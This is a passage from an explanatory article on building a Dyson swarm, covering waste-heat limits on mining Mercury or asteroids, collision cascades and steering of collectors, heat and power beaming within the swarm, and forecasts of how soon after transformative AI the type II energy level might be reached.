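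In September Musk went further, predicting on X that industry on the Moon and Mars would grow much faster than by doubling every year until it reached natural limits, according to Rochefort (2026), *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles*. That would be faster than both the NASA team's assumption and Binder's estimate for Earth, but no published design supports the forecast. The natural limits are also low compared with those of a Dyson swarm. The Moon and Mars together receive about 3.4 × 10^16 W of sunlight, and using all of it would take human power use through fewer than 11 of the 44 doublings.

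Work done off Earth so far is much more modest. Between 2021 and 2023, the MOXIE instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian air. Astronauts on the International Space Station have printed plastic parts since 2014 and metal ones since 2024, using material brought from Earth. Other equipment has run only on Earth. In 2008 and 2010, NASA and its partners tested small processing plants for extracting oxygen from soil on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, according to Metzger and colleagues. Kovac reported in August 2026 that Starship had deployed 20 Starlink satellites on a recent test flight and was being prepared for its 14th.

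The NASA team suggested a sequence of tests that shows how much work remains. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. The system would then make other useful products, then its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from raw soil. The team expected the last step to be the hardest. The oxygen experiments cover a small part of that step, and the printers cover a small part of the one before it, but neither produced a machine that could make another. If a factory on Earth copied itself from ordinary rock, and engineers recorded everything they had to bring in from outside, that would give the first measurements of both closure and replication time.

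## Does waste heat prevent a planet from being taken apart quickly?

Waste heat would almost certainly stop machines from mining the whole of Mercury in 31 years, however fast they could copy themselves. It would be a much smaller obstacle to building a swarm of very thin collectors, which needs only about a thousandth of the planet.

The waste heat objection predates the 31-year estimate. When Bradbury proposed beaming power down to Mercury in 1999, he conceded that the power might eventually exceed the capacity of "any possible cooling technologies". Leitl replied that this was a very stringent constraint and that Bradbury had misidentified the bottleneck.

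### How fast Mercury can lose heat

Machines turn part of the energy they use into heat. Mercury has almost no air and no water to carry heat away, so apart from whatever leaves with the cargo, the heat must escape as radiation from the surface. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the most that a surface can radiate:

P = σAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square metres, T is the temperature in kelvins, and σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. Doubling the temperature lets a surface shed 16 times as much heat. Mercury's surface covers about 7.5 × 10^13 square metres.

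The table assumes that for every joule that goes into lifting material, another heats the planet, as would happen if the launching equipment were 50% efficient. Armstrong and Sandberg assume at least that efficiency for the electromagnetic guns that would send their probes to other galaxies. Lifting all of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules.

| Surface temperature | Power radiated | Time if the surface stayed the same size | Time as the planet shrinks |
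|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 W | 13,000 years | 22,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10^19 W | 840 years | 1,400 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 W | 170 years | 280 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 W | 50 years | 90 years |

A smaller planet has less surface to radiate heat from, but its weaker gravity makes each kilogram easier to lift. For a planet of uniform density these two effects cancel exactly, so at a given temperature the launchers can remove the same mass every year from start to finish. At 1,000 K that is about 1.5 × 10^19 kilograms a year. Once the planet reaches its heat limit, the total mass removed grows linearly, and adding launchers doesn't speed up removal.

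thequantummilkman made the same assumption about heat and concluded that dismantling Mercury would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years, which agrees with the table. He also notes that rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K and boil by about 3,000 K. Tantalum hafnium carbide, which has one of the highest melting points known, melts at around 4,000 K. In a mailing-list post, Sandberg (1997), in *Dyson spheres are not dark*, guessed that diamond could stand about 4,000 K but that nanoscale devices would probably break down at 1,000 K.

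Complex machinery might therefore work only under the conditions in the first row, and even 1,000 K is hot enough to melt aluminium. Refrigerators could keep the machines cooler than the ground, but they would add heat. If the equipment were kept at 400 K and its radiators ran at 1,000 K, the radiators would have to emit at least 2.5 joules for every joule removed from the equipment.

Waste heat would become a limit early in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. In the rerun of their model, if nine-tenths of the power beamed to Mercury became heat there, the surface would reach 1,000 K soon after year 23, when the launchers would have removed about four millionths of the planet. The surface would reach 4,000 K by year 29, when only 0.1% of the planet would be gone.

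### How efficient would the machines have to be?

At 1,000 K, Mercury could radiate about 4.2 × 10^27 joules in 31 years. That is 0.23% of the energy needed to lift the planet's material into space, so the machines could release only about one joule of heat for every 430 joules of lifting, or 13 kilojoules per kilogram lifted. Crushing and grinding ore on Earth commonly takes more than that, at tens of kilojoules per kilogram.

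The real allowance for waste heat would be smaller, because most of the mass in the model leaves in the last four years. If the heat were spread over those years, it would have to stay below about 0.03% of the lifting energy. When half the planet remained, the launchers in the rerun would be removing mass about 12,000 times faster than the heat limit allows at 1,000 K.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off the planet. If the other nine-tenths heated the planet, all the times in the table would be nine times longer. But much of that energy would go into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing material, which factories could do in orbit, where their radiators could cover a far larger area than Mercury's surface.

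Digging, receiving the beamed power and launching the material would still heat the planet. In 1999 Bradbury estimated that receivers tuned to a single colour of laser light could turn 70% to 90% of it into electricity. If the receivers and the launchers were each 90% efficient, every joule that went into lifting material would produce 0.23 joules of heat, and dismantling the planet would take about 5,200 years if it stayed at 1,000 K as it shrank. It would take about 450 years if each were 99% efficient, and about 45 years at 99.9%. These times don't count heat from digging.

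Armstrong and Sandberg write that electromagnetic guns could in theory approach 100% efficiency if they used superconductors. But superconductors work only when very cold, and these would have to operate on a planet hot enough to glow red.

### Could mirrors deliver enough power?

In online discussions of the preprint, one critic argued that mirrors could send at most about 10^15 W to Mercury, because no arrangement of mirrors or lenses can make sunlight brighter than the surface of the Sun. The principle is correct, but the limit it sets is nearly five million times higher than the critic's figure. At that limit, the Sun would appear to fill the whole sky from every point on Mercury's surface.

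Each square metre of the Sun's surface emits about 6.3 × 10^7 W. If every square metre of Mercury's surface received that much, the total would be about 5 × 10^21 W. The Sun's radius is 285 times Mercury's, and dividing the Sun's output by the square of 285 gives the same answer. The critic used a ratio of half a million instead of 285.

Sandberg replied that the collectors would turn sunlight into electricity or microwaves and beam the energy to receivers on Mercury, and that he and Armstrong had not assumed mirrors would light the planet. The preprint describes mirrors, but they focus light onto converters inside the swarm. The critic answered that concentrating the energy by any method would break the second law of thermodynamics. This is wrong, because the collectors would shed part of the energy as heat into cold space, and the law allows the rest to heat a target to any temperature.

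Heat would stop the mining of Mercury long before the power available from mirrors became the limit. At 1,000 K, the planet can radiate less than a thousandth of the power that mirrors could deliver.

The mirror limit does rule out one of thequantummilkman's own suggestions: using mirrors to aim all the Sun's light at Mercury until it reached 97,000 K and its atoms flew off into space. Mirrors could not heat Mercury beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K. At that temperature, iron atoms move at an average of 1.5 kilometres per second and silicon atoms at 2.1, well below Mercury's escape velocity of 4.25.

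Heating the planet further with lasers until it vaporised might get around the heat limit, because no machine on the ground would need to survive. Bradbury proposed condensing the vapour on thin radiating surfaces up to about 100,000 kilometres from Mercury, but he conceded that moving the material from there into orbits around the Sun would be an "orbital nightmare". Nobody has worked out how to recover the material.

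### Other ways to get rid of the heat

Mercury itself could absorb some of the heat. If rock and metal store about 500 joules per kilogram for each degree, warming the whole planet by 1,000 degrees would take 1.7 × 10^29 joules, or 9% of the energy needed to lift its material into space. But heat spreads only about 25 metres through rock in a decade. And most of Mercury's mass is in its core, which is probably already close to 2,000 K.

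Leitl suggested sending heat away with the cargo. A kilogram that left 1,000 degrees hotter than it started would carry off about half a megajoule. Unlike radiation, this method removes more heat when the launchers work faster, so it sets no fixed limit on speed. Lifting takes an average of 5.5 megajoules per kilogram over the whole project, so for the cargo to carry off all the waste heat, the receivers and launchers together would have to be about 92% efficient. Bradbury imagined launching molten rock in crucibles made of sapphire or tungsten carbide. Sending heat away with the cargo is more promising than storing it underground, but material from the core would already be hot, and Leitl doubted that the launchers' coils could stay cool enough.

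Another option is to give the planet a larger radiating surface. *Easy ways to orbit* (Bradbury, 2000) describes a canopy of solar cells raised above Mercury on hydraulic lifters, and Bradbury had earlier suggested putting radiators on tall towers. A canopy at 1,000 K would need about 430 times Mercury's area to radiate as much heat as the lifting energy over 31 years, so it would have to stand nearly 50,000 kilometres above the ground. If each kilogram of coolant carried a megajoule, the pumps would have to move more than five times as much mass as the launchers.

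thequantummilkman also considers throwing material only a few hundred metres up, where a heavy scoop on a fast orbit would catch it. This would take roughly a kilojoule per kilogram on the ground, and most of the waste heat would end up in the scoop, which could radiate it in space. The scoop would hit the material at more than 4 kilometres per second, however, and each kilogram would release about as much energy as two kilograms of TNT. He leaves open how large a scoop would have to be to survive this and how soon it could fly again.

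To avoid having to lift material off a planet, Freeman Dyson described in his Web of Stories interview making the planet part of an electrical machine that would spin it faster and faster until material flew off the equator. According to Armagh Planetarium's *whatever happened to dyson spheres*, his 1966 design had metal grids on the planet and solar-powered satellites that applied magnetic fields to them. Large electric motors on Earth waste a few percent of their power. If 3% of the energy needed to dismantle Mercury became heat on its surface, radiating that heat away at 1,000 K would take about 400 years, though the spinning planet would flatten and have more surface to radiate from.

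Spinning Mercury up by pushing one side of it with light would produce far more waste heat. With the Sun's whole output, the equator would reach escape velocity in about 14 years (thequantummilkman gives 11 because he slightly underestimates Mercury's moment of inertia). But the light would carry more than 100,000 times as much energy as the planet gained by spinning faster, and much of that energy would become heat.

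Smashing the dwarf planet Ceres into Mercury would free some material immediately. The impact would release about 7% of the energy needed to dismantle Mercury if Ceres followed the path that takes the least energy to set up. Much of the energy released would heat the rest of Mercury, making later mining harder.

### A thinner swarm

The builders need none of these methods if their goal is to build a swarm rather than to remove Mercury entirely. If the collectors were iron film weighing 8 grams per square metre, like the thin film in Armstrong and Sandberg's preprint, a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need 0.1% of the planet's mass.

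Engineers have made films close to this weight. *Deflective Sunshades* (2026) describes a solar sail two thousandths of a millimetre thick that NASA tested in Earth orbit, and a proposed sail that would weigh 2 grams per square metre. Sunlight would push away anything lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre. At that weight, a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun would have a mass of about 2 × 10^20 kilograms, and one closer in would need less.

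The next table shows how long the lifting would take at Mercury's heat limit. It again assumes that each joule of lifting produces one joule of heat, and that all the waste rock stays on the ground.

| Collector weight per square metre | Share of Mercury | Lifting time at 1,000 K | Lifting time at 600 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 grams | 1.3% | 280 years | 2,200 years |
| 8 grams | 0.1% | 23 years | 175 years |
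| 2 grams | 0.03% | 6 years | 44 years |
| 0.8 grams | 0.01% | 2 years | 18 years |

Ordinary machinery would be more likely to survive at 600 K, about the melting point of lead, but the planet would shed heat only an eighth as fast. Unless mirrors shaded the ground, sunlight would also account for more than a quarter of the heat the planet could shed at that temperature. More efficient equipment could offset much of this slowdown. With receivers and launchers that were each 90% efficient, lifting a swarm of 8-gram film from shaded ground at 600 K would take about 41 years.

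If waste heat limits how fast material can be lifted, the lifting time is proportional to the weight of the collectors. Their weight had much less effect in the original model.

The weight is also uncertain, because a collector has to generate electricity and beam it elsewhere, which the bare film of a solar sail does not. If converters, wiring and radiators brought the average to 100 grams per square metre, the lifting would take centuries at 1,000 K. The case for a fast swarm therefore depends on large, light mirrors that concentrate sunlight onto a few small converters.

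In his reply to the online criticism, Sandberg said that since writing the preprint he had come to prefer sheets of foil so light that the pressure of sunlight holds them up against the Sun's gravity. These sheets are called statites because they hover instead of orbiting. He concluded that he would no longer need Mercury, only the biggest asteroids. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* compares the mass of a complete shell of statites to that of a small moon or large asteroid. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds that some arrangements of such reflectors can keep their positions without active control.

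### Mining asteroids instead

Smaller bodies can shed more heat for their mass. If the waste heat equals the lifting energy, the time needed to dismantle a body at a given temperature is proportional to the cube of its radius and the square of its density. At 1,000 K, dismantling all of Ceres would take about 25 years, compared with 22,000 years for Mercury. A swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, made of film weighing 8 grams per square metre, would use just over a third of Ceres's mass.

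This comparison overstates the asteroids' advantage, because lifting a kilogram off Ceres takes only about 0.13 megajoules, while digging it up may produce as much heat as on Mercury. If mining and processing left one megajoule of heat per kilogram on Ceres, removing enough material for the swarm would take almost 70 years at 1,000 K. On asteroids 100 kilometres across, which have more surface for their mass, it would take about 23 years. Because so little gravity holds the rock down, miners could also let it drift away and process it in space, in which case heat would hardly limit them.

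The main drawback is weaker sunlight. In the middle of the asteroid belt, a collector receives about a fiftieth as much power as it would near Mercury. A swarm that stayed there would also have to cover a much larger sphere, and with film weighing 8 grams per square metre, it would need about seven times the mass of the whole belt. The collectors would therefore have to travel inward, which takes almost a year.

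thequantummilkman suggests starting on Mercury, where sunlight is strong, and moving to the asteroids once the planet could take no more heat. Sandberg also sees heat as a reason to spread mining across many asteroids, although he thinks it is less of a problem than deciding how many of each machine to build at each stage.

### Which target survives?

The Sun's power output is a poor guide to how fast a planet could be dismantled, because the planet must also radiate the waste heat. *Ground to Dust* (2025), a study of how swarms break up, calculates that taking Earth apart would require only a few days of the Sun's output. If the work produced as much waste heat as the energy used for lifting, Earth would need about 245,000 years to radiate that heat at 1,000 K, even if its surface stayed the same size.

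The blog post *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* concludes that a Dyson swarm would take at least several centuries and more likely many millennia. In the comments, its author calls waste heat the biggest problem for dismantling even Mercury within centuries. That is reasonable for mining a whole planet, but it doesn't apply to a swarm that uses a thousandth of a planet.

Adding the 1,000 K heat limit to the Mercury model gives a rough estimate of how long such a swarm would take to build. With 8-gram film and the original five-year delay, the launchers reach the limit after about 11 years. They then work at a constant rate for 23 years, and the last collectors take five more years to make and position, for a total of about 39 years. With 2-gram film the total is 21 years, and with 100-gram collectors it is about three centuries. The heat limit therefore allows a thin swarm to be built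 in a few decades, if mining equipment can work on ground at 1,000 K or waste much less energy on cooler ground.

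## Would the finished swarm work, and how long would it last?

A swarm of thin collectors could keep working as long as something steered and repaired it. If the steering failed, collisions might destroy a complete swarm within days. Most of the difficulties are with upkeep, but heat, shadowing and worn-out collectors could also slow construction.

### Why the orbits cross

Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre. Any two of these planes meet in a line, so two circular orbits of the same size but different tilts cross at two points. To catch light leaving the Sun in every direction, some collectors must pass over its poles and others over its equator. Collectors on orbits at right angles would meet at 42 kilometres per second at Earth's distance from the Sun and 68 kilometres per second at Mercury's.

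The planets avoid one another because each keeps to its own distance from the Sun. Rings of collectors could do the same, but they would need a lot of room. Matching the area of a complete sphere at Mercury's distance would take about 116 million rings, each a kilometre wide. If each ring needed a kilometre of clearance, the rings would extend over 116 million kilometres, twice Mercury's distance from the Sun. Thin sheets facing the Sun could pass much closer together, but only under very precise control.

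### What happens without steering

In *Ground to Dust*, the Oxford astronomer Brian Lacki calculates how long a swarm would survive without guidance. For collectors on random orbits, in a swarm about as deep as its distance from the Sun, the average time before a given collector hits another is roughly:

t = P / (2πF)

P is the time a collector takes to orbit the Sun, and F is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of a complete sphere. For a complete swarm, t is 58 days at Earth's distance and two weeks at Mercury's. Making the collectors thinner doesn't help, because t depends on their area, not their mass.

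The swarm would break up much sooner than this, because each collision produces fragments that hit other collectors. Lacki simulated this cascade by calculating how many pieces in each mass range the collisions would create and destroy. He assumed collectors would be slightly tougher than today's satellites, which start to break up at impact speeds of around 0.3 kilometres per second.

The first fragments are too small to shatter a collector, but they blast craters in the collectors they hit, and some of the debris from those craters is large enough to shatter other collectors. In the model, a complete random swarm at Earth's distance lasts 2.3 days. The same formula gives about six hours at Mercury's distance, where collisions are faster and more frequent.

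These times may be underestimates for collectors made of thin film. The model's rules for debris come largely from experiments that fired projectiles into solid targets such as rock, but a small fragment might punch a neat hole through film a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Two whole collectors that collided at 68 kilometres per second would still destroy each other.

An orderly swarm would last longer. Lacki prefers circular rings whose tilt changes gradually with distance from the Sun, so that neighbouring collectors move in nearly the same direction. But Jupiter's gravity slowly stretches circular orbits into ellipses if they tilt more than about 39 degrees from Jupiter's orbit. Lacki estimates that this would destroy a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun within a few hundred thousand years.

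Sunlight could disturb thin collectors far sooner, because any sideways push from it changes their orbits. By Lacki's formula, this could take as little as 1.7 orbits, or about five months near Mercury, for film weighing 8 grams per square metre. It would take at least 200 years for the collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, which weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre. The thin films that ease the heat problem on Mercury would therefore need much closer control.

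### What steering and repair cost

Lacki accepts that active steering could prevent the cascade. As a rough example, a collector 100 metres wide with a day's warning could avoid a collision by changing its speed by only about a millimetre per second. Near Mercury, a collector made of film weighing 8 grams per square metre could do this in three seconds by tilting so that a tenth of sunlight's push acted sideways. In a complete random swarm, the collector would have to dodge about once every two weeks.

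Heavy collectors could also manage without fuel. At Earth's distance, sunlight could change the speed of a collector weighing a tonne per square metre by 0.14 kilometres per second every thousand years. Correcting an orbit that had become 1% elliptical would take about 0.3 kilometres per second, and Jupiter's pull takes tens of thousands of years to distort an orbit that much. Lacki also suggests that passing collectors could catch each other with tethers and fling themselves onto new paths. Rockets would be a poor choice for long-term upkeep, because the propellant they need grows exponentially with the total change in speed.

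Predicting the collectors' positions looks harder than propelling them. A collector near Mercury travels about 4 million kilometres in a day, and the controllers would need to predict its position a day ahead to within tens of metres. Working collectors could dodge a dead one if they could track it, but a single collision might produce more fragments than anyone could track.

Repair machines would have to gather the wreckage and turn it into new collectors. Lacki imagines self-replicating machines doing this for millions of years. Sunlight would blow the finest dust out of the solar system, so the swarm would need some fresh material to replace it.

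### Could sunlight hold the collectors up?

Statites, the hovering foils that Sandberg came to prefer, would avoid the high-speed crossings. Suppose a foil absorbs all the light that hits it and has a mass of m per square metre. With L as the Sun's output, M its mass, G the gravitational constant, c the speed of light and r the distance, the outward push on each square metre equals the inward pull when:

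L / (4πr²c) = GMm / r²

The distance cancels, leaving m = L / (4πGMc), or about 0.77 grams per square metre. A perfect mirror gets twice the push, so it could weigh up to 1.5 grams per square metre, the same as aluminium foil about 0.0006 millimetres thick. But a mirror is only useful if it sends its light to a converter. If the converter is attached to the mirror, the reflected light pushes the converter back towards the Sun, and the limit for the pair falls to about 0.77 grams again, including the wiring, radiators and controls.

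Partial support from sunlight helps little. Light pressure would offset about a tenth of the sun's gravity on a film weighing 8 grams per square meter, so the film would orbit only 5% more slowly than a heavy object at the same distance.

A hovering foil would also have to adjust to changes in the Sun's brightness, which varies by about 0.1% over its 11-year cycle. If the brightness rose by that much and stayed there, a foil at Earth's distance that made no adjustment would drift about 3 million kilometres in a year. Lacki estimates that the Sun's gradual brightening would push unattended foils out of the solar system within about 100,000 years.

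*Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (McInnes, 2025) shows that a rigid shell can hold its position without steering if it surrounds the smaller of two bodies that orbit each other. This doesn't apply to a shell around the Sun, which is a thousand times heavier than even Jupiter, and the study doesn't account for the strength of materials.

McInnes's second study, *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, examines structures that the pressure of starlight holds up against gravity. A uniform reflecting disc is always unstable, but a reflector supported by a heavier ring can be stable. A swarm of hovering reflectors is normally unstable too, but it can stabilise itself if it forms a dense cloud around the star. This is probably because the reflectors shade one another, so one that drifts outwards through the cloud receives less light and gravity pulls it back. The shading would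 also reduce the power available to the outer reflectors.

### Getting rid of the heat

A collector has to convert sunlight into useful power, radiate the remaining heat, and either use the power there or send it elsewhere. Getting rid of heat becomes harder as the swarm fills up. A lone panel can radiate heat to space from both faces, but in a complete swarm only the outer face can, because heat from the inner face lands on other collectors or the Sun.

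The table shows the temperature of a flat black panel that sends away a fifth of the sunlight as useful power.

| Distance from the Sun | Sunlight per square metre | Lone panel | Panel in a complete swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's | 9,080 W | 230°C | 325°C |
| Earth's | 1,361 W | 40°C | 99°C |
| 2.13 times Earth's | 300 W | −59°C | −18°C |

Silicon solar cells lose about 0.4% of their output for each degree of warming, so they would work poorly in a complete swarm at Earth's distance and hardly at all near Mercury. Using the power where it is generated would heat the panels further, because all of it would turn into heat there. To radiate the Sun's whole output at 27°C, the swarm's outer surface would have to be 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, with 20 times the area of a sphere at Mercury's distance.

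Colder radiators would let the swarm convert sunlight more efficiently, but they would need more area. Wright's review, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), concludes that the extra material makes very cold swarms unlikely, though temperatures of about 100 K (−173°C) are not unreasonable.

Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, designs a partial swarm of silicon solar cells, which need a black coating to stay cool enough to work efficiently. Peters places them at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, partly to limit their effect on Earth's climate. The swarm would use 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon and produce 1.56 × 10^25 W of electricity, or 4% of the Sun's output.

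That much silicon would weigh 39% as much as Mercury, which could not supply it because the planet is mostly iron. If the cells were 20% efficient, they would cover about a fifth of the sphere and weigh half a kilogram per square metre. Silicon of that weight would be about 0.2 millimetres thick, close to the thickness of the cells in today's panels. Using much thinner cells would greatly reduce the material needed.

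### Sending the power elsewhere

A beam spreads as it travels, and its width on arrival is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the transmitter. A 20-metre transmitter sending one-centimetre microwaves over the distance from the Sun to Earth would produce a spot 75,000 kilometres across. An infrared laser of the same width, with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, would produce a spot 7.5 kilometres across. Collectors would therefore need to use lasers or work together as very large microwave transmitters.

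A planet could shed the heat from only a tiny part of a complete swarm's power, so most of the industry or computing that used the power would have to be in the swarm.

### Smith's mirrors around Mars

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) proposes a much smaller project, with 5.5 billion mirrors orbiting Mars. It uses mirrors rather than solar cells because they are easier to manufacture, and robots would make them from Martian metals. Each mirror would be 20 metres wide and weigh 290 kilograms with its controls. The mirrors would reflect sunlight onto ground stations, which would turn it into electricity and beam it to Earth. The target is 18.5 terawatts, the world's energy use in 2019.

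With a single mass driver launching one mirror every five seconds, Smith's project would not reach its target within 125 years. In a second version, Smith adds a mass driver every year and puts 90% of the power back into construction, which cuts the time to 47 years, or about 50 including setting up the first equipment.

Those 47 years correspond to one doubling every 17 months. At that pace, the project would launch about 2 billion mirrors in its final year, but 47 mass drivers could launch only 300 million. If the stated launch rate were a real limit, construction would take nearly 60 years.

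The design has other gaps:

- Smith places Mars at 1.88 times Earth's distance from the Sun instead of 1.52, which understates the sunlight by about a third. But the count of mirrors also ignores the time they spend in Mars's shadow, nearly half of each orbit, so the two errors partly cancel.
- The mirrors would orbit only 55 kilometres up. Spacecraft use the Martian air to slow down at around 100 kilometres, so the mirrors would fall almost at once.
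- The power would arrive at a receiver of 0.15 square kilometres in Earth orbit. A single receiver of that size would face about twice the intensity of light at the Sun's surface. Reducing this to ordinary sunlight would take some 90,000 receivers.

A higher orbit and more receivers could fix the last two problems at extra cost. Lighter mirrors would save material, but *Exploring The Orbital Stability Of Large, Lightweight Mirrors Around Exoplanets* (Cowing, 2026) reports that starlight significantly alters the orbits of mirrors weighing a gram per square metre. Smith's mirrors are about 900 times heavier per square metre.

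Even if everything worked, the design could not grow into a type II project. Smith puts its limit at about 155 terawatts, only about eight times the world's present energy use, with mirrors covering half the space around Mars.

### Three different totals

Smith's swarm would deliver 18.5 terawatts to Earth, or one part in 21 trillion of the Sun's output. Its mirrors would catch about 670 terawatts of sunlight, which stations on Mars would turn into 98 terawatts of electricity. The abstract describes the swarm's efficiency as 0.74% to 2.77% of the Sun's output, which read literally would be around 10^25 W, but these percentages are the share of the light striking the mirrors that reaches users on Earth.

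A complete swarm needs the same distinction between power caught, converted and delivered. The first total depends on how much the collectors shade one another. Wright's *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) considers collectors that avoid collisions but not shadows. If their total area is A and their distance from the Sun is R, the share of sunlight they catch is about:

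1 − e^(−A/4πR²)

Collectors with the same total area as the sphere would catch only 63% of the light. The table shows the power at each stage if the swarm converts a third of that light and delivers half of the converted power to users. K is the position on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale.

| Total | Power | K |
|---|---|---|
| Light caught | 2.4 × 10^26 W | 2.04 |
| Useful power after conversion | 8.1 × 10^25 W | 1.99 |
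| Power delivered | 4.0 × 10^25 W | 1.96 |

On Sagan's scale, all three round to type II. None reaches the 4 × 10^26 W in Kardashev's original definition, and Peters's swarm, at 1.92, produces less than a twentieth of that. Anyone who claims that a civilisation would reach type II therefore has to state which total and threshold they mean. The choice of total has less effect on the date, because the largest in the table is only six times the smallest, a difference of 2.6 doublings.

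### Which problems would slow construction?

Jupiter's pull and the Sun's gradual brightening act too slowly to affect construction. Steering would have to work from early on, because even at 1% of its full area, a swarm on random orbits near Mercury would have a collision time of less than four years. But steering needs little energy or material, so it would add little to the building time if the control system worked.

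Because collectors would shadow one another, catching 90% of the Sun's light would take collectors with 2.3 times the area of the sphere. While the swarm was doubling every eight and a half months, the extra area would take only ten more months to build. If waste heat on Mercury limited the supply of material, the extra area would increase the time needed to lift enough for 8-gram film from 23 years to 53. Heat within the swarm could also force the builders to use tougher collectors or place them farther out, where they would need more area for the same power.

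The swarm could remain unfinished if its collectors wore out too quickly. If each 8-gram collector lasted only ten years and none of its material were reused, a swarm supplied as fast as Mercury's heat limit allowed would stop growing at about 43% of the full area, because old collectors would fail as fast as new ones arrived. Recycling them in orbit would remove that cap on the swarm's area, but the recycling plants for a complete swarm would have to process about a billion tonnes of worn-out film every second.

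## How soon after transformative AI could the type II level be reached?

Transformative AI means AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Forecasts of how long it would then take to build a Dyson swarm range from about two years to many decades, and none includes a full engineering plan. Most come from interviews, online discussions and forecasting platforms, and several forecasters call their own numbers guesses.

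### The forecasts and their bases

In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Patel asked the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere. Christiano put the chance at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He meant a sphere that captures roughly a billion times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth, or nearly half the Sun's output. His 2030 figure assumed that AI would take over human jobs only about two years before the sphere existed.

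For human power use to reach the type II level in two years, it would have to double 43 times, or once every 17 days. That is close to the pace Binder calculated for copying a power grid alone, and it leaves no time to invent anything. Christiano called his numbers "pretty made up". He also described the growth as a factor of about a billion, but it would be more than eight trillion.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Epoch AI quotes, expects "truly sci-fi technologies" a year or two after AI takes over research. Her examples are molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Her forecast covers only the invention of these technologies, but building could follow quickly. Nanotechnology that doubled every week could grow from capturing a gigawatt to capturing the Sun's entire output in 13 months if nothing else slowed it down.

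Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI, made a simpler estimate in an online discussion. A seed of 10^9 kilograms, or a million tonnes, would have to grow by a factor of 10^14 to match Mercury's mass of roughly 10^23 kilograms. That takes about 47 doublings, or about four years at one doubling a month. He said the estimate ignored heat, and suggested that mining many cold asteroids might avoid the problem.

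The arithmetic is right, and a swarm of 8-gram film would need only 38 of those doublings. But the monthly doubling is an assumption. In an earlier discussion, Kokotajlo recalled that grass doubles in about a month and that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in about a year. Neither is strong evidence, because grass doesn't make machines and a car factory doesn't make car factories.

A writer on space governance expects construction of the swarm to start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives, and to take between 20 and 60 years. That would complete it between about 2055 and 2120. The range comes from an unpublished rerun of Armstrong and Sandberg's model that includes refining costs and considers asteroids instead of Mercury. Nobody else can check the range, and the writer calls it a subjective opinion. If this swarm also started from one square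 kilometre of panels, it would have to double every 4 to 13 months to finish in that time, which is in line with Binder's estimates for industry on Earth.

Sceptics in these discussions mostly doubt the growth rate. One put the chance of a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%, because energy use has never doubled in less than about 18 years and a sizeable power plant takes five to ten years to build. Another participant replied that Dyson spheres were plausible within five years of AGI if policy didn't restrict growth. Past growth in energy use is weak evidence, since it comes from an economy that needs workers. Construction time is better evidence, although solar farms are much faster to build than large conventional plants.

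Forecasters on Metaculus give much lower odds. The 46 who had answered *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) by November 2025 put the chance at 0.3%. The forecast in December 2024 was 1%. On a related question, the median forecast for world energy use five years after AGI was 422,000 terawatt-hours a year, about 2.4 times the present level.

Metaculus' *When will humanity use more than one millionth of the sun's energy* (2020) makes no assumption about AI. Its 63 forecasters had a median answer of 2314 and gave a 25% chance of a date before 2103. On a thinly traded play-money market, traders gave a 25% chance that a structure would capture 1% of the Sun's output by 2100, and a 41% chance by 2200.

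The table converts these forecasts into an average doubling time, with no allowance for development.

| Forecast | Period covered | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | 2 years, from AI doing human jobs to nearly half the Sun's output | 17 days |
| Kokotajlo | 4 years, from a million-tonne seed to the mass of Mercury | 1 month (assumed) |
| Participant who replied to the sceptic | Under 5 years from AGI to a Dyson sphere | Under 6 weeks |
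| Writer on space governance | 20 to 60 years of construction | 4 to 13 months |
| will_aldred's page, related question on energy use | First 5 years after AGI | 4 years |
| Metaculus, median date for a millionth of the Sun's output | About 290 years from 2024 | 12 years |

The Metaculus forecast for energy use agrees well with Binder's model, in which the first doubling on Earth takes about four years. A swarm could therefore be very unlikely five years after AGI and still be likely after twenty, so the 0.3% is only weak evidence about the longer period.

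Forecasters also use the term "Dyson sphere" for very different amounts of power. In *Which occurs first*, a forum post about a bet, it means 17 exawatts (1.7 × 10^19 W), or one part in 22 million of the Sun's output. Present power use would have to double about 20 times to reach that level, and 44 times to match the whole Sun. The poster bet that this smaller sphere would be built before real GDP, the usual measure of economic output, grew fivefold. A reader objected that building it would itself expand the economy far more than fivefold. That seems right in any ordinary sense of growth, but Epoch AI notes that real GDP is an odd enough measure that it might even fall during full automation.

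### The least studied part

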